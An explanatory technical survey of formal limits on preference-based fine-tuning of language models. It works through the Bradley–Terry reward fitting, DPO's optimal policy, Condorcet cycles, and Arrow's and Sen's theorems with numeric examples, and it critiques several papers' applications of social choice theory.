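# Formal impossibility and misspecification results for preference-based fine-tuning

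## How do comparisons become a trained model, and where can a theorem find a limit?

Preference-based fine-tuning means training a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Developers apply it once a model can already produce fluent text and follow instructions. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models and, soon after, ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of several stages in current training, along with training the model to imitate good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

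Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems about what preference-based fine-tuning cannot do. Some are impossibility results, which show that no procedure of a certain kind can have every property on a list. Others are misspecification results, which show how the fit is distorted, even with unlimited data, when the data did not arise in the way the fitted model assumes. Much of this work borrows from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences are combined into a collective decision. Reading it takes some knowledge of the training procedure and a few terms from voting theory.

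### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. It gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π_ref(y|x). Developers sample several answers to one prompt and ask human raters which they prefer. They ask for comparisons because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can write down rules for one (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a courteous apology with a new deadline, and the other begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." If a rater picks the apology, that choice is one data point.

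For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The comparisons covered 33,000 prompts, and the contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The remaining 27% or so could reflect carelessness or real differences in taste, and the distinction matters for what follows.

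The developers next fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives one number to answer y for prompt x. Fitting it requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. A rater prefers y to y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′) = e^(r(x,y)) / (e^(r(x,y)) + e^(r(x,y′))) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. The chance is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the rater perceives each answer's true reward plus some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the formula follows exactly. Under this assumption,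 all disagreement is error around a reward that everybody shares.

Developers then choose the parameters θ of the reward model by maximum likelihood, that is, so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the loss

L(θ) = − Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)),

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons, y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ the one the rater rejected. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes nothing, so one answer's reward can sit at zero by convention.

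### From the score to a model

With the reward model fixed, developers adjust the language model π so that its answers earn a high reward. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and so maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π || π_ref),

where y is an answer drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π || π_ref) is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours answers that the reference model seldom gives. The penalty exists because the reward model is only accurate near the kind of answers on which it trained, and because pure reward-chasing would reduce the model to a few high-scoring replies. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. (Notation varies: Halpern and colleagues write the penalty weight as 1/β, so a large β in their formulas is a small one here.)

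This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. For a given prompt, put both terms under one average:

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β · E[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β)) )].

The quantity π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β) does not sum to one over answers, so divide it by its total, Z(x), to get a proper probability distribution q(y|x). The objective becomes −β·KL(π || q) + β log Z(x). The model has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments coincide. So the maximum lies at π = q:

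π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this formula describes an ideal case, in which the language model can represent any distribution over answers and the optimisation finds the true maximum.

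Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to x, and substituted this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), therefore aims at the same optimum but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

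### Raters as voters

When raters disagree, fitting one reward to all of them resembles counting votes, and the theorems use voting terms. A preference profile is the collection of all raters' rankings or comparisons. Answer A beats answer B by majority when more than half of the raters prefer A to B. A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer by majority.

A profile may have no Condorcet winner. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it arises here even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

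Two rules for scoring answers recur in the literature. The Borda count scores an answer by its average share of wins against the other answers, so the margin of each win or loss matters. The Copeland rule scores an answer by how many others it beats by majority, so a win with 51% of the vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

### Five raters, three answers

An example shows how the training procedure relates to the voting rules. Three raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two others rank them B, C, A. None of the raters makes a mistake or changes their mind.

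A beats both B and C with 60% of the raters, so A is the Condorcet winner. All five raters put B above C, so the Copeland rule ranks the answers A, B, C, with two, one and no victories. The Borda count instead ranks B first. A's win shares average (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, B's average (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and C's average (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. The points system used in Borda elections, as defined in Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*, gives the same order. Each ranking awards two points for first place, one for second and none for last, so A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2.

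If raters compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a balance condition, which Halpern and colleagues trace back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win probabilities, summed over its opponents, equal its summed win shares in the data. With A's reward fixed at 0, B's reward is about 0.305 and C's is about −1.24.

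| Comparison | Share of raters | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Each answer's fitted shares add up to the required total. A's, for example, are 0.42 and 0.78, which sum to 1.2. But the fitted share is wrong for every pair, and the fit reverses the preference between A and B. It ranks B first, as the Borda count does, because the two rankings always match when each answer has its own free score.

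The third answer, C, causes this. Without C, the fit on the remaining pair is exact, with A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Including C lowers A's fitted score because two raters place A below C, while none place B below C.

Combining votes before training can also change the outcome. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. In the example, this removes the two dissenters' votes, so every label favours A over B, A over C and B over C. The rewards then follow the Copeland order A, B, C, and the gaps between them grow without limit because no finite gap fits such one-sided data best. The same five people therefore put B first if every vote is kept, and A first if only the majority's verdicts are.

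The last step is optimisation. If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability and β is 1, the trained model answers A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, it answers B 95% of the time and C almost never, though the figure depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β. The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives A 60%, B 20% and C 20%, then at β = 1 the trained model answers A 65% of the time, B 29% and C 6%, so A remains the most common answer although B has the highest reward.

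### Three places where a limit can enter

One limit comes from representing comparisons by a single score for each answer. Scores rank the answers to a prompt, so they cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A. For the Condorcet cycle above, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and so assigns 50% to every pair, although the raters split 67 to 33. Profiles without a cycle can also fail to fit, because the Bradley–Terry formula makes odds multiply. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 each time, so the model must give A over C odds of 2.25, or 69%, but the real share can differ. A single rater whose choices form a cycle is enough to cause the problem.

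Combining raters is a separate difficulty. In the five-rater example, a score fitted to any one rater can reproduce that rater's ranking perfectly. But pooling the rankings means that any decision between A and B overrules at least one rater, and the Borda and Copeland rules overrule different raters. Neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons from the same five raters would help, because someone must still choose whose preference to override.

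Optimisation can introduce a limit even when the reward is correct. The optimal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, so how often it gives an answer need not match the share of raters who favour that answer. As β approaches zero, the model gives only the answer with the highest reward, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes as always picking the Borda winner. If the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, the trained model will hardly ever give that answer either, even when the reward matches the raters' split exactly. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

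A failure in a trained model can have more than one of these causes. In the five-rater example, A ends at 5% partly because the fit ranks B above A and partly because a weak penalty turns a reward gap of 0.30 into odds of about 21 to 1. A different voting rule would put A first but leave B with a very low probability. Raising β would bring the odds closer to even, with B still ahead.

### Questions to put to an impossibility theorem

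Classical voting theory assumes a fixed list of candidates and fixed voters who each submit a complete ballot. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists how preference-based training differs. The possible prompts and answers are endless, each rater sees only a few of them, and the resulting model has to score answers that no rater has seen. A proof that needs full rankings from everyone may still be instructive about training, but someone has to show that it carries over. The same is true of proofs that assume a score can be set independently for every answer, or that optimisation reaches the exact maximum.

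Most theorems in this field prove that a bad case exists, by constructing one profile on which a method misbehaves, but not that typical cases are bad. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that classical guarantees are typically worst-case and ignore how real data are distributed, which can make them too pessimistic about methods that do well in practice. The five-rater example is also a constructed case. If a fraction p of raters rank the answers A, B, C and everyone else ranks them B, C, A, then A's win shares add up to 2p and B's to 2 − p, so the fit puts A first when p exceeds two thirds. The fit differs from the majority's first choice only when p lies between one half and two thirds, so there is no conflict with four raters against one.

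*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that when a single rater labels each comparison, RLHF always ranks a Condorcet winner first. The proof concerns the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels, who may not be the Condorcet winner in the population. Suppose that in the example a randomly drawn rater labels each pair, with a fresh draw every time. A, the Condorcet winner among the five people, wins both of its comparisons in the labels with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the three labels form a cycle. If many similar prompts share a reward model, their pooled labels roughly match the population's shares. A difference remains if the raters differ from the people who will use the model. OpenAI's 40 contractors, for example, had passed a screening test.

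Rankings record which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so they cannot show how much harm a fit does by overruling the majority. Suppose the three raters in the majority value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the two others value B at 1 and A at 0. B then averages 0.94 and A 0.6, so B was the better choice. Suppose instead that the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the others value B at 1 and A at 0.8. The rankings are the same, but A now averages 0.92 and B 0.46, so choosing B loses half of the available value. Social choice theorists measure this risk by distortion, which Halpern and colleagues define as the best achievable average value divided by the average value of what the method chose, in the worst case over all valuations that could have produced the observed comparisons.

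## Does Arrow's theorem rule out a fair single reward model?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about procedures that combine individual rankings into one collective ranking. He listed properties that a good procedure might have and showed that no procedure has them all when there are more than two alternatives to rank. Several authors have since applied the theorem to preference-based fine-tuning, which turns raters' comparisons into one reward and therefore one ranking of the answers to each prompt.

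### Arrow's conditions and why they clash

Arrow assumed a fixed set of alternatives and a fixed, finite list of people, each of whom ranks all the alternatives, with ties allowed. A procedure assigns a collective preference to each preference profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure yields a result for every possible profile.
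- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the result follows in every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the two results also rank x against y the same way.

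Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Majority voting on each pair, for example, meets all of them except social ordering, which it violates whenever a Condorcet cycle occurs.

A standard proof shows that the other four conditions produce a dictator. Call a group decisive if, for any x and y, the result puts x above y whenever all its members do. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. A smaller group is decisive if it prevails over everyone else on one pair in a single profile. Suppose all its members prefer A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and the result puts A above B. Now let the members rank A above B and B above C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The result still puts A above B, by independence, and puts B above C, by weak Pareto. Because the result is a ranking, it must also put A above C.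 This holds however the others rank A against C, so by independence the result puts A above C in every profile where all the members do. Repeating the step with other alternatives shows the same for every pair, so the group is decisive.

Any decisive group of two or more people can be split into two parts, G and H. Suppose G ranks the answers A, B, C, H ranks them B, C, A, and everyone else ranks them C, A, B, which makes a Condorcet cycle. G and H both prefer B to C, so the result puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, then G has won on that pair against everyone else, so G alone is decisive. Otherwise C is at least level with A, so B is above A, which only H wanted, and H alone is decisive. Every decisive group of two or more therefore contains a smaller one, and repeated splitting ends with a single person.

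### Mishra's argument about RLHF

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) treats raters as voters and stretches of conversation as the alternatives, which each rater ranks by their own reward function. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that any voting rule with the Pareto property, transitivity and independence must give all authority to one rater, even if the raters represent the users perfectly. Mishra also concludes, from a theorem by Amartya Sen, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible." The paper recommends that developers disclose their voting rule when they publish a model and build models for specific groups of users.

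Arrow proved that no voting rule meets all five of his conditions. This differs from Mishra's frequent summary, that there is no "unique" voting rule. Dropping one condition leaves many rules that meet the other four, and those rules can disagree.

Mishra illustrates this with three conversations, where 30% of raters rank them 1 > 2 > 3, 45% rank them 2 > 3 > 1, and 25% rank them 3 > 1 > 2. These rankings form a Condorcet cycle, since 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Mishra says plurality voting selects conversation 1 and a ranked-choice majority rule selects conversation 2, but these winners are swapped. Plurality selects 2, which has 45% of first-place votes. Ranked-choice voting eliminates 3, transfers its votes to 1, and elects 1 with 55%. The two rules still disagree, so the error doesn't affect Mishra's point.

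*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which every answer wins under some reasonable voting rule. Ranked-choice voting puts A first, the Borda count puts C first, and a rule that discards the narrowest majority in a cycle puts B first.

### Which condition the fitted reward gives up

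Suppose every rater compares every pair of answers and the reward model can give each answer any score. The raters' rankings then determine the win shares, the win shares determine the Bradley–Terry rewards, and the rewards rank the answers. Fitting the model is therefore a procedure in Arrow's sense, so it must break at least one of the theorem's conditions.

A single reward model fitted to pooled labels can handle any profile of rankings, provided developers add a small penalty on large rewards to keep them finite when the votes are one-sided. It always yields a ranking, because rewards are numbers. It respects unanimity because it orders answers as the Borda count does, and an answer that everyone prefers to another collects more wins. A reward model that cannot score each answer freely may lose this property. The pooled model also has no dictator, since swapping two raters' rankings doesn't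 change any win share. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves more generally that a procedure that treats people interchangeably cannot have a dictator. The dictator in Mishra's conclusion therefore cannot arise when developers pool the labels and ignore who gave them.

The remaining condition is independence. In the five-rater example, three raters ranked the answers A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. Suppose the three now prefer C to B, so their ranking becomes A, C, B. No rater has changed their preference between A and B.

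| | Majority ranks A, B, C | Majority ranks A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer A to B | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted probability of A over B | 42% | 63% |
| Order of the rewards | B, A, C | A, C, B |
| Trained model's use of A (β = 0.1, equal reference probabilities) | 5% | 93% |
| Trained model's use of B | 95% | under 1% |

When opinions change only about C, the trained model switches from nearly always answering B to nearly always answering A. Deleting C also puts A first, as the fit on the remaining pair showed, but that doesn't test independence, which compares two preference profiles over the same alternatives. Arrow motivated the condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example doesn't fit the condition, because a candidate's death changes no one's preferences.

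So Arrow's theorem identifies the property that a Bradley–Terry fit must violate if it satisfies the other four. It does not show that training fails, or how often violating that property changes the answers users receive.

### Is independence worth having?

One argument for independence is that violating it lets raters manipulate the result. If the three raters in the majority really ranked the answers A, B, C, they could make A win by falsely placing C above B, as in the table, and two of the three would be enough. The Borda count is open to this kind of manipulation, and Borda reportedly answered that he meant his scheme for honest people. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting a less pressing concern in RLHF, where there are very many alternatives and the result is a score rather than a winner. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026)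 describes work by Kleine Buening and colleagues on raters who manipulate noisy pairwise labels, and on a learning method that limits what they gain.

A second reason for independence is specific to training. The other answers in the comparisons are usually sampled from a model, so without independence the ranking of A and B depends partly on what else the model happened to produce. A developer can reverse their order by sampling a different C, without asking anyone to compare A and B again.

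The case against independence is also strong. Gerry Mackie, a political scientist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the condition excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would require the collective ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Reward models face a more basic difficulty, because they can only score an unseen answer by using comparisons of other answers. If raters have compared A with C and C with B, but never A with B, the Bradley–Terry model uses the first two comparisons to estimate the missing one. Strict independence forbids this inference.

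Stanford's textbook chapter on aggregation shows that the Borda count still satisfies a weaker condition. Its winner cannot switch from one answer to another if every voter keeps both the order of those two answers and the number of alternatives between them. In the example, the majority moved C between A and B, so the weaker condition allows the switch. The reasoning behind the condition is that a rater who puts other answers between A and B probably prefers A by a wider margin. That is sometimes true, but the number of answers between them also depends on which answers the developers sampled.

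### Changing the other premises

Arrow's remaining premises can also give way, with mixed results.

Asking for less than a full ranking helps little. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for procedures that only pick a winner or a set of acceptable alternatives. Allan Gibbard showed that allowing indifference to be intransitive also helps little, because it leaves only oligarchies, in which a group decides the outcome when its members all agree and each member has a veto.

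Restricting the profiles helps more. With three people and three alternatives, Arrow's theorem applies only to procedures that handle all 2,197 possible profiles, including some that may never occur. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always gives a ranking with the median voter's favourite at the top. On these profiles, majority voting can meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

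The original five-rater profile is single-peaked when A, B and C are ordered from shortest to longest. Three raters like the shortest answer best, and two like the middle one best and prefer long to short. Majority voting ranks the answers A, B, C without breaking any of Arrow's conditions, yet the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. The loss of independence here comes from the fitting method, not Arrow's theorem, and keeping only the majority's preference on each pair before training would avoid it. But real answers differ in accuracy, tone, caution and much else, so single-peaked preferences are a reasonable assumption only for narrow choices.

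Richer input can also avoid the impossibility. If raters grade each answer on a shared scale such as "excellent" to "terrible", ranking the answers by their median grade meets all the conditions, restated for grades, when the number of raters is odd. But the grades have to mean the same to everyone. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that a close relative of Arrow's impossibility returns when people may have very different thresholds for each grade. Sen found that numerical utilities likewise do not remove the impossibility unless they are comparable between people. *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) also contends that the paradox of social choice can be solved if preference intensities are known, and that knowing them includes some comparison between people.

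Bradley–Terry rewards are fitted only to raters' choices, so they don't necessarily measure how strongly raters prefer an answer. A gap of 1 between two rewards may mean that every rater prefers the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always prefer it. Even if we knew the true intensities, we would still have to decide how to combine them. In the earlier example, where a majority of the five raters valued A at 1 and B at 0.9, the average favours B but the median favours A.

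Arrow's procedures also return one result for each profile, whereas a language model can randomize its answers. Developers could draw a rater at random each time and give that rater's favourite answer. The chance that the drawn rater ranks A above B would then equal the share of raters who prefer A to B, whatever they think of C, and the model would never give an answer that every rater ranks below the same alternative. In the original five-rater profile, the model would answer A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. The Bradley–Terry route with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities gave 38%, 51% and 11%.

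Conitzer and colleagues see a case for random answers to controversial questions, since any single answer leaves out relevant considerations. They also suggest listing several representative answers in one reply. With a random draw, however, if one rater in a hundred favours a dangerous answer, the model gives it one time in a hundred.

### Sen's theorem and private preferences

Mishra's stronger conclusion depends on Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen started from the idea that some choices, such as whether to have pink walls or white ones, should belong to one person whatever the majority thinks. His condition, minimal liberalism, requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of alternatives. No procedure can satisfy minimal liberalism, weak Pareto and an unrestricted domain together. Mishra calls Sen's theorem stronger than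 Arrow's because it assumes neither independence nor full transitivity. But Arrow's does not assume minimal liberalism, so neither theorem implies the other.

Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd person and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person's first choice is that the prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

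- Prude: nobody reads it, the prude reads it, the lewd person reads it.
- Lewd: the prude reads it, the lewd person reads it, nobody reads it.

The prude has the final say over whether the prude reads the book or nobody does, and prefers nobody, so nobody reading beats the prude reading. The lewd person has the same right over their own reading and prefers to read, so the lewd person reading beats nobody reading. But both would rather the prude read it than the lewd person, so by weak Pareto the prude reading beats the lewd person reading, and every outcome loses to another.

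Mishra adapts the story to three statements about a political party: it is fascist (1), it is not fascist (2), or the matter is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3, and concludes that the result is inconsistent. But the ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies every requirement, since both raters prefer 3 to 1 and B prefers 2 to 3. Mishra's setup also gives A no protected choice, although minimal liberalism requires one. Letting A decide between 1 and 2 would produce a contradiction, because A's choice puts 1 above 2, B's puts 2 above 3, and the raters' agreement puts 3 above 1. Alternatively, B's ranking could be 1, 2, 3, which would match the lewd person's.

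Even with the rankings corrected, the example is a poor analogue of Sen's setting, because one public statement about a party is not a private matter for either rater. The alternatives in Sen's setting, as *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009) explains, are complete descriptions of society. For a language model with many users, such a description would include each user's answer. A user's preference is private if they care only about their own answer.

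If one user wants blunt feedback, another wants gentle feedback, and neither cares what the other gets, the model can give each what they want. This is the best outcome for both users, so it respects their rights and satisfies weak Pareto. Sen's conflict requires what Stanford's chapter calls nosy preferences, such as not wanting other people to receive bomb-making instructions. Both characters in the book example have such preferences.

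If a model instead gives everyone the same answer, no two outcomes differ for only one user, so there is no private choice to protect. When users disagree, someone is bound to be disappointed, which is clear without a theorem. But a single reward model doesn't force the same answer on everyone, because the reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x, which can include the user's wishes. In Mishra's example, a student does not want to encounter language they consider racist. A model can respect that request if the student states it and training rewards following it. Users who state no preference still get whatever the pooled comparisons favoured, which is one of the arguments for personalised models.

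### How much of voting theory carries over?

Dai and Fleisig reject the view that Arrow's theorem makes public input to AI systems untenable. They argue that which conditions are worth having depends on the decision. They also restate several voting conditions to apply to reward scores. For example, their unanimity condition requires that if everyone in the population values one answer above another by more than ε, the first answer's score must also be higher by more than ε.

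The translation can change a condition's meaning. The translated version of Condorcet consistency compares average utilities across the population, whereas a Condorcet winner needs only a majority against each alternative. With the valuations above, A beats B by three votes to two, but the translated condition ranks B higher because its average utility is higher.

Conitzer and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to choose an aggregation method deliberately. They read the literature since Arrow as showing that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires weakening independence of irrelevant alternatives, which leaves many methods to compare. They add that applying voting theory requires first deciding what the alternatives are, which could be a few sampled replies, all possible replies, or probability distributions over replies.

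In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) grants that Arrow's formal conditions "do not transfer directly", because RLHF fits continuous rewards with a probabilistic method, whereas Arrow considered rankings. Gârbacea still claims that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values. That claim is sound, but it doesn't need Arrow's theorem, because any set of preferences on which two reasonable rules disagree is enough to establish it. Gârbacea also concedes too much about Arrow's conditions. When each answer has its own freely fitted score and every pair of answers gets equal weight, the order of the fitted rewards depends only on the raters' rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies in full.

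*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as a social choice function and cites Arrow and Sen, but its proof uses neither theorem. The paper assumes that each cultural group judges every action acceptable or unacceptable, and it calls a model universally aligned if the model only takes actions that all groups accept. It then assumes that some action is acceptable to one group and not to another, and concludes that no single model can satisfy everyone. This does not follow from the stated assumptions. If one group accepts actions a and b and the other accepts only b, a model that always chooses b satisfies both. The conclusion requires a situation in which no action is acceptable to all groups, and then it is true by definition.

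Another of their results shows how the value each group receives falls as the number of groups grows. Each of N groups values its one favourite action at 1 and every other action at ε. If the model chooses each favourite with equal probability, each group gets an average value of ε + (1 − ε)/N. With ε = 0.1 and a minimum acceptable value of 0.5, the model satisfies both groups when N = 2 but no group when N ≥ 3. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the even split. Habib and colleagues derive a similar even split by maximising welfare when each group accepts only its own action. In that case every mixture of the actions gives the same total welfare, so choosing the even split requires a separate commitment to equal treatment.

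Qiu makes the closest attempt to apply Arrow's theorem itself to training. In this framework, a procedure receives only a random sample of people's opinions on a random sample of issues, as a reward model does, and must return a collective ranking for every issue. Qiu proves that, for issues with three or more outcomes, no procedure can satisfy sampled versions of the Pareto property and independence and also settle, as the sample grows, on a definite order for every pair of outcomes on which the population is not evenly split. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks, treats each block as a voter, and applies Arrow's theorem. Requiring a definite order excludes procedures that stay random, such as drawing a rater each time.

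This version assumes that any combination of rankings is possible, but a real model can express only some. Qiu extends the theorem to cases where only some combinations are permitted. The impossibility still holds if, on some issue, three or more outcomes form a cycle in which each can always move above the next. This means that if a permitted combination ranks an outcome below the next one in the cycle, swapping the two gives another permitted combination. Qiu suggests that habits from pretraining limit a language model's options in this way, but gives examples rather than measurements.

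Qiu's results are encouraging for issues with only two outcomes. With enough samples, choosing the permitted result that agrees with the most sampled votes comes close to the best achievable agreement with the population. Qiu counts the pairwise comparisons used in alignment as two-outcome issues and notes that independence of irrelevant alternatives does not apply to them, because there is no third alternative.

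But comparing answers two at a time does not reduce the alternatives to two, because a single score still has to put all the answers in one ranking. Take Mishra's profile again, where 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. The ranking that agrees with the most votes is 2, 3, 1, which goes against the 55% who prefer 1 to 2. Now suppose the 25% of raters who ranked the answers 3, 1, 2 move 3 to the bottom. Nobody has changed their mind about 1 against 2, but the ranking that agrees with the most votes is now 1, 2, 3. Independence fails again, because votes about 3 can change how the score orders 1 and 2.

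## Can one reward score represent what a group prefers?

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible preference profile. A narrower question is whether some score can match the preferences of one particular group. In a loose match, the answer that most raters prefer in each pair gets the higher score. In an exact match, the Bradley–Terry formula also recovers the size of each majority from the gap between the two scores.

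### Agreeing with every majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* when a reward score can loosely match a group's preferences, meaning that it agrees with the majority on every pair of answers. For a prompt with at least three answers, where no pair splits the raters exactly in half, such a score exists if and only if the group has no Condorcet cycle.

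A cycle rules out such a score because each answer in the cycle would need a higher score than the next, so the first would need a higher score than itself. Conversely, if there is no cycle, some answer beats all the others. Otherwise, we could start at any answer and keep moving to one that beats it until we returned to an answer already visited, which would complete a cycle. We can give the unbeaten answer the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest, using lower scores each time.

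Any cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves, so it is enough to check triples. Suppose the shortest cycle had more than three answers, with W beating X, X beating the next answer, and so on to Z, which beats W. If Z beat X, we could drop W and get a shorter cycle. So X beats Z, and then W, X and Z form a cycle of three.

The theorem shows that a suitable score exists, but training may not find it. The earlier five-rater example has no cycle, yet its Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A. Liu and colleagues also use this example, with the answers relabelled.

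### How often do cycles occur?

Three answers can be ranked in six ways, so the percentage of raters who hold each ranking describes any group. When Liu and colleagues sampled these mixes of percentages at random, with every mix equally likely, about 6% were cyclic, meaning that majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Real groups may not be spread evenly over the possible mixes, so cycles could be more or less common among them.

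For larger numbers of answers, they suppose that m raters each rank all n answers independently. In one version, known as impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. The other version is the Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight λ. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. Equal weights bring back impartial culture. In both versions, with at least three raters,

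P(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁·e^(−c₂n),

so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Under impartial culture the constants c₁ and c₂ are the same for any number of raters. Under the Luce model they depend on m and on the smallest and largest weights, which must stay within fixed bounds.

The proof for three raters with uniformly random rankings starts with a single group of three answers, which forms a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in 18. If n is a multiple of three, the n answers can be split into n/3 separate groups of three. Whether one group is cyclic is independent of the others, so the chance that none is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 16% with nine answers, 52% with 39 and 95% with 159. The true chances are higher, because the bound ignores most of the possible triples. With nine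 answers, it uses only three of the 84, and on average between four and five of the 84 are cyclic.

### Cycles in the panel and cycles in the population

Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLHF "will fail to effectively represent human preferences". Their model doesn't support this conclusion for the population the raters come from.

The Luce model is equivalent to a race in which each answer finishes after a random time, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate λ, and the rater ranks the answers in order of arrival. The probability that answer i finishes before answer j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). With reward r = log λ, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. So under this model, one score matches the whole population exactly, and any cycle in the majority preferences comes from asking a small panel.

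Suppose three answers have weights 4, 2 and 1. In the population, 67% prefer the first to the second, 67% the second to the third, and 80% the first to the third. The majority preferences of a panel of three raters form a cycle 2.5% of the time. For this to happen, the panel's majority must differ from the population's on at least one pair, so the probability of a cycle falls towards zero as the panel grows. A developer who fitted a score to the population would lose nothing by ignoring the panel's cycle.

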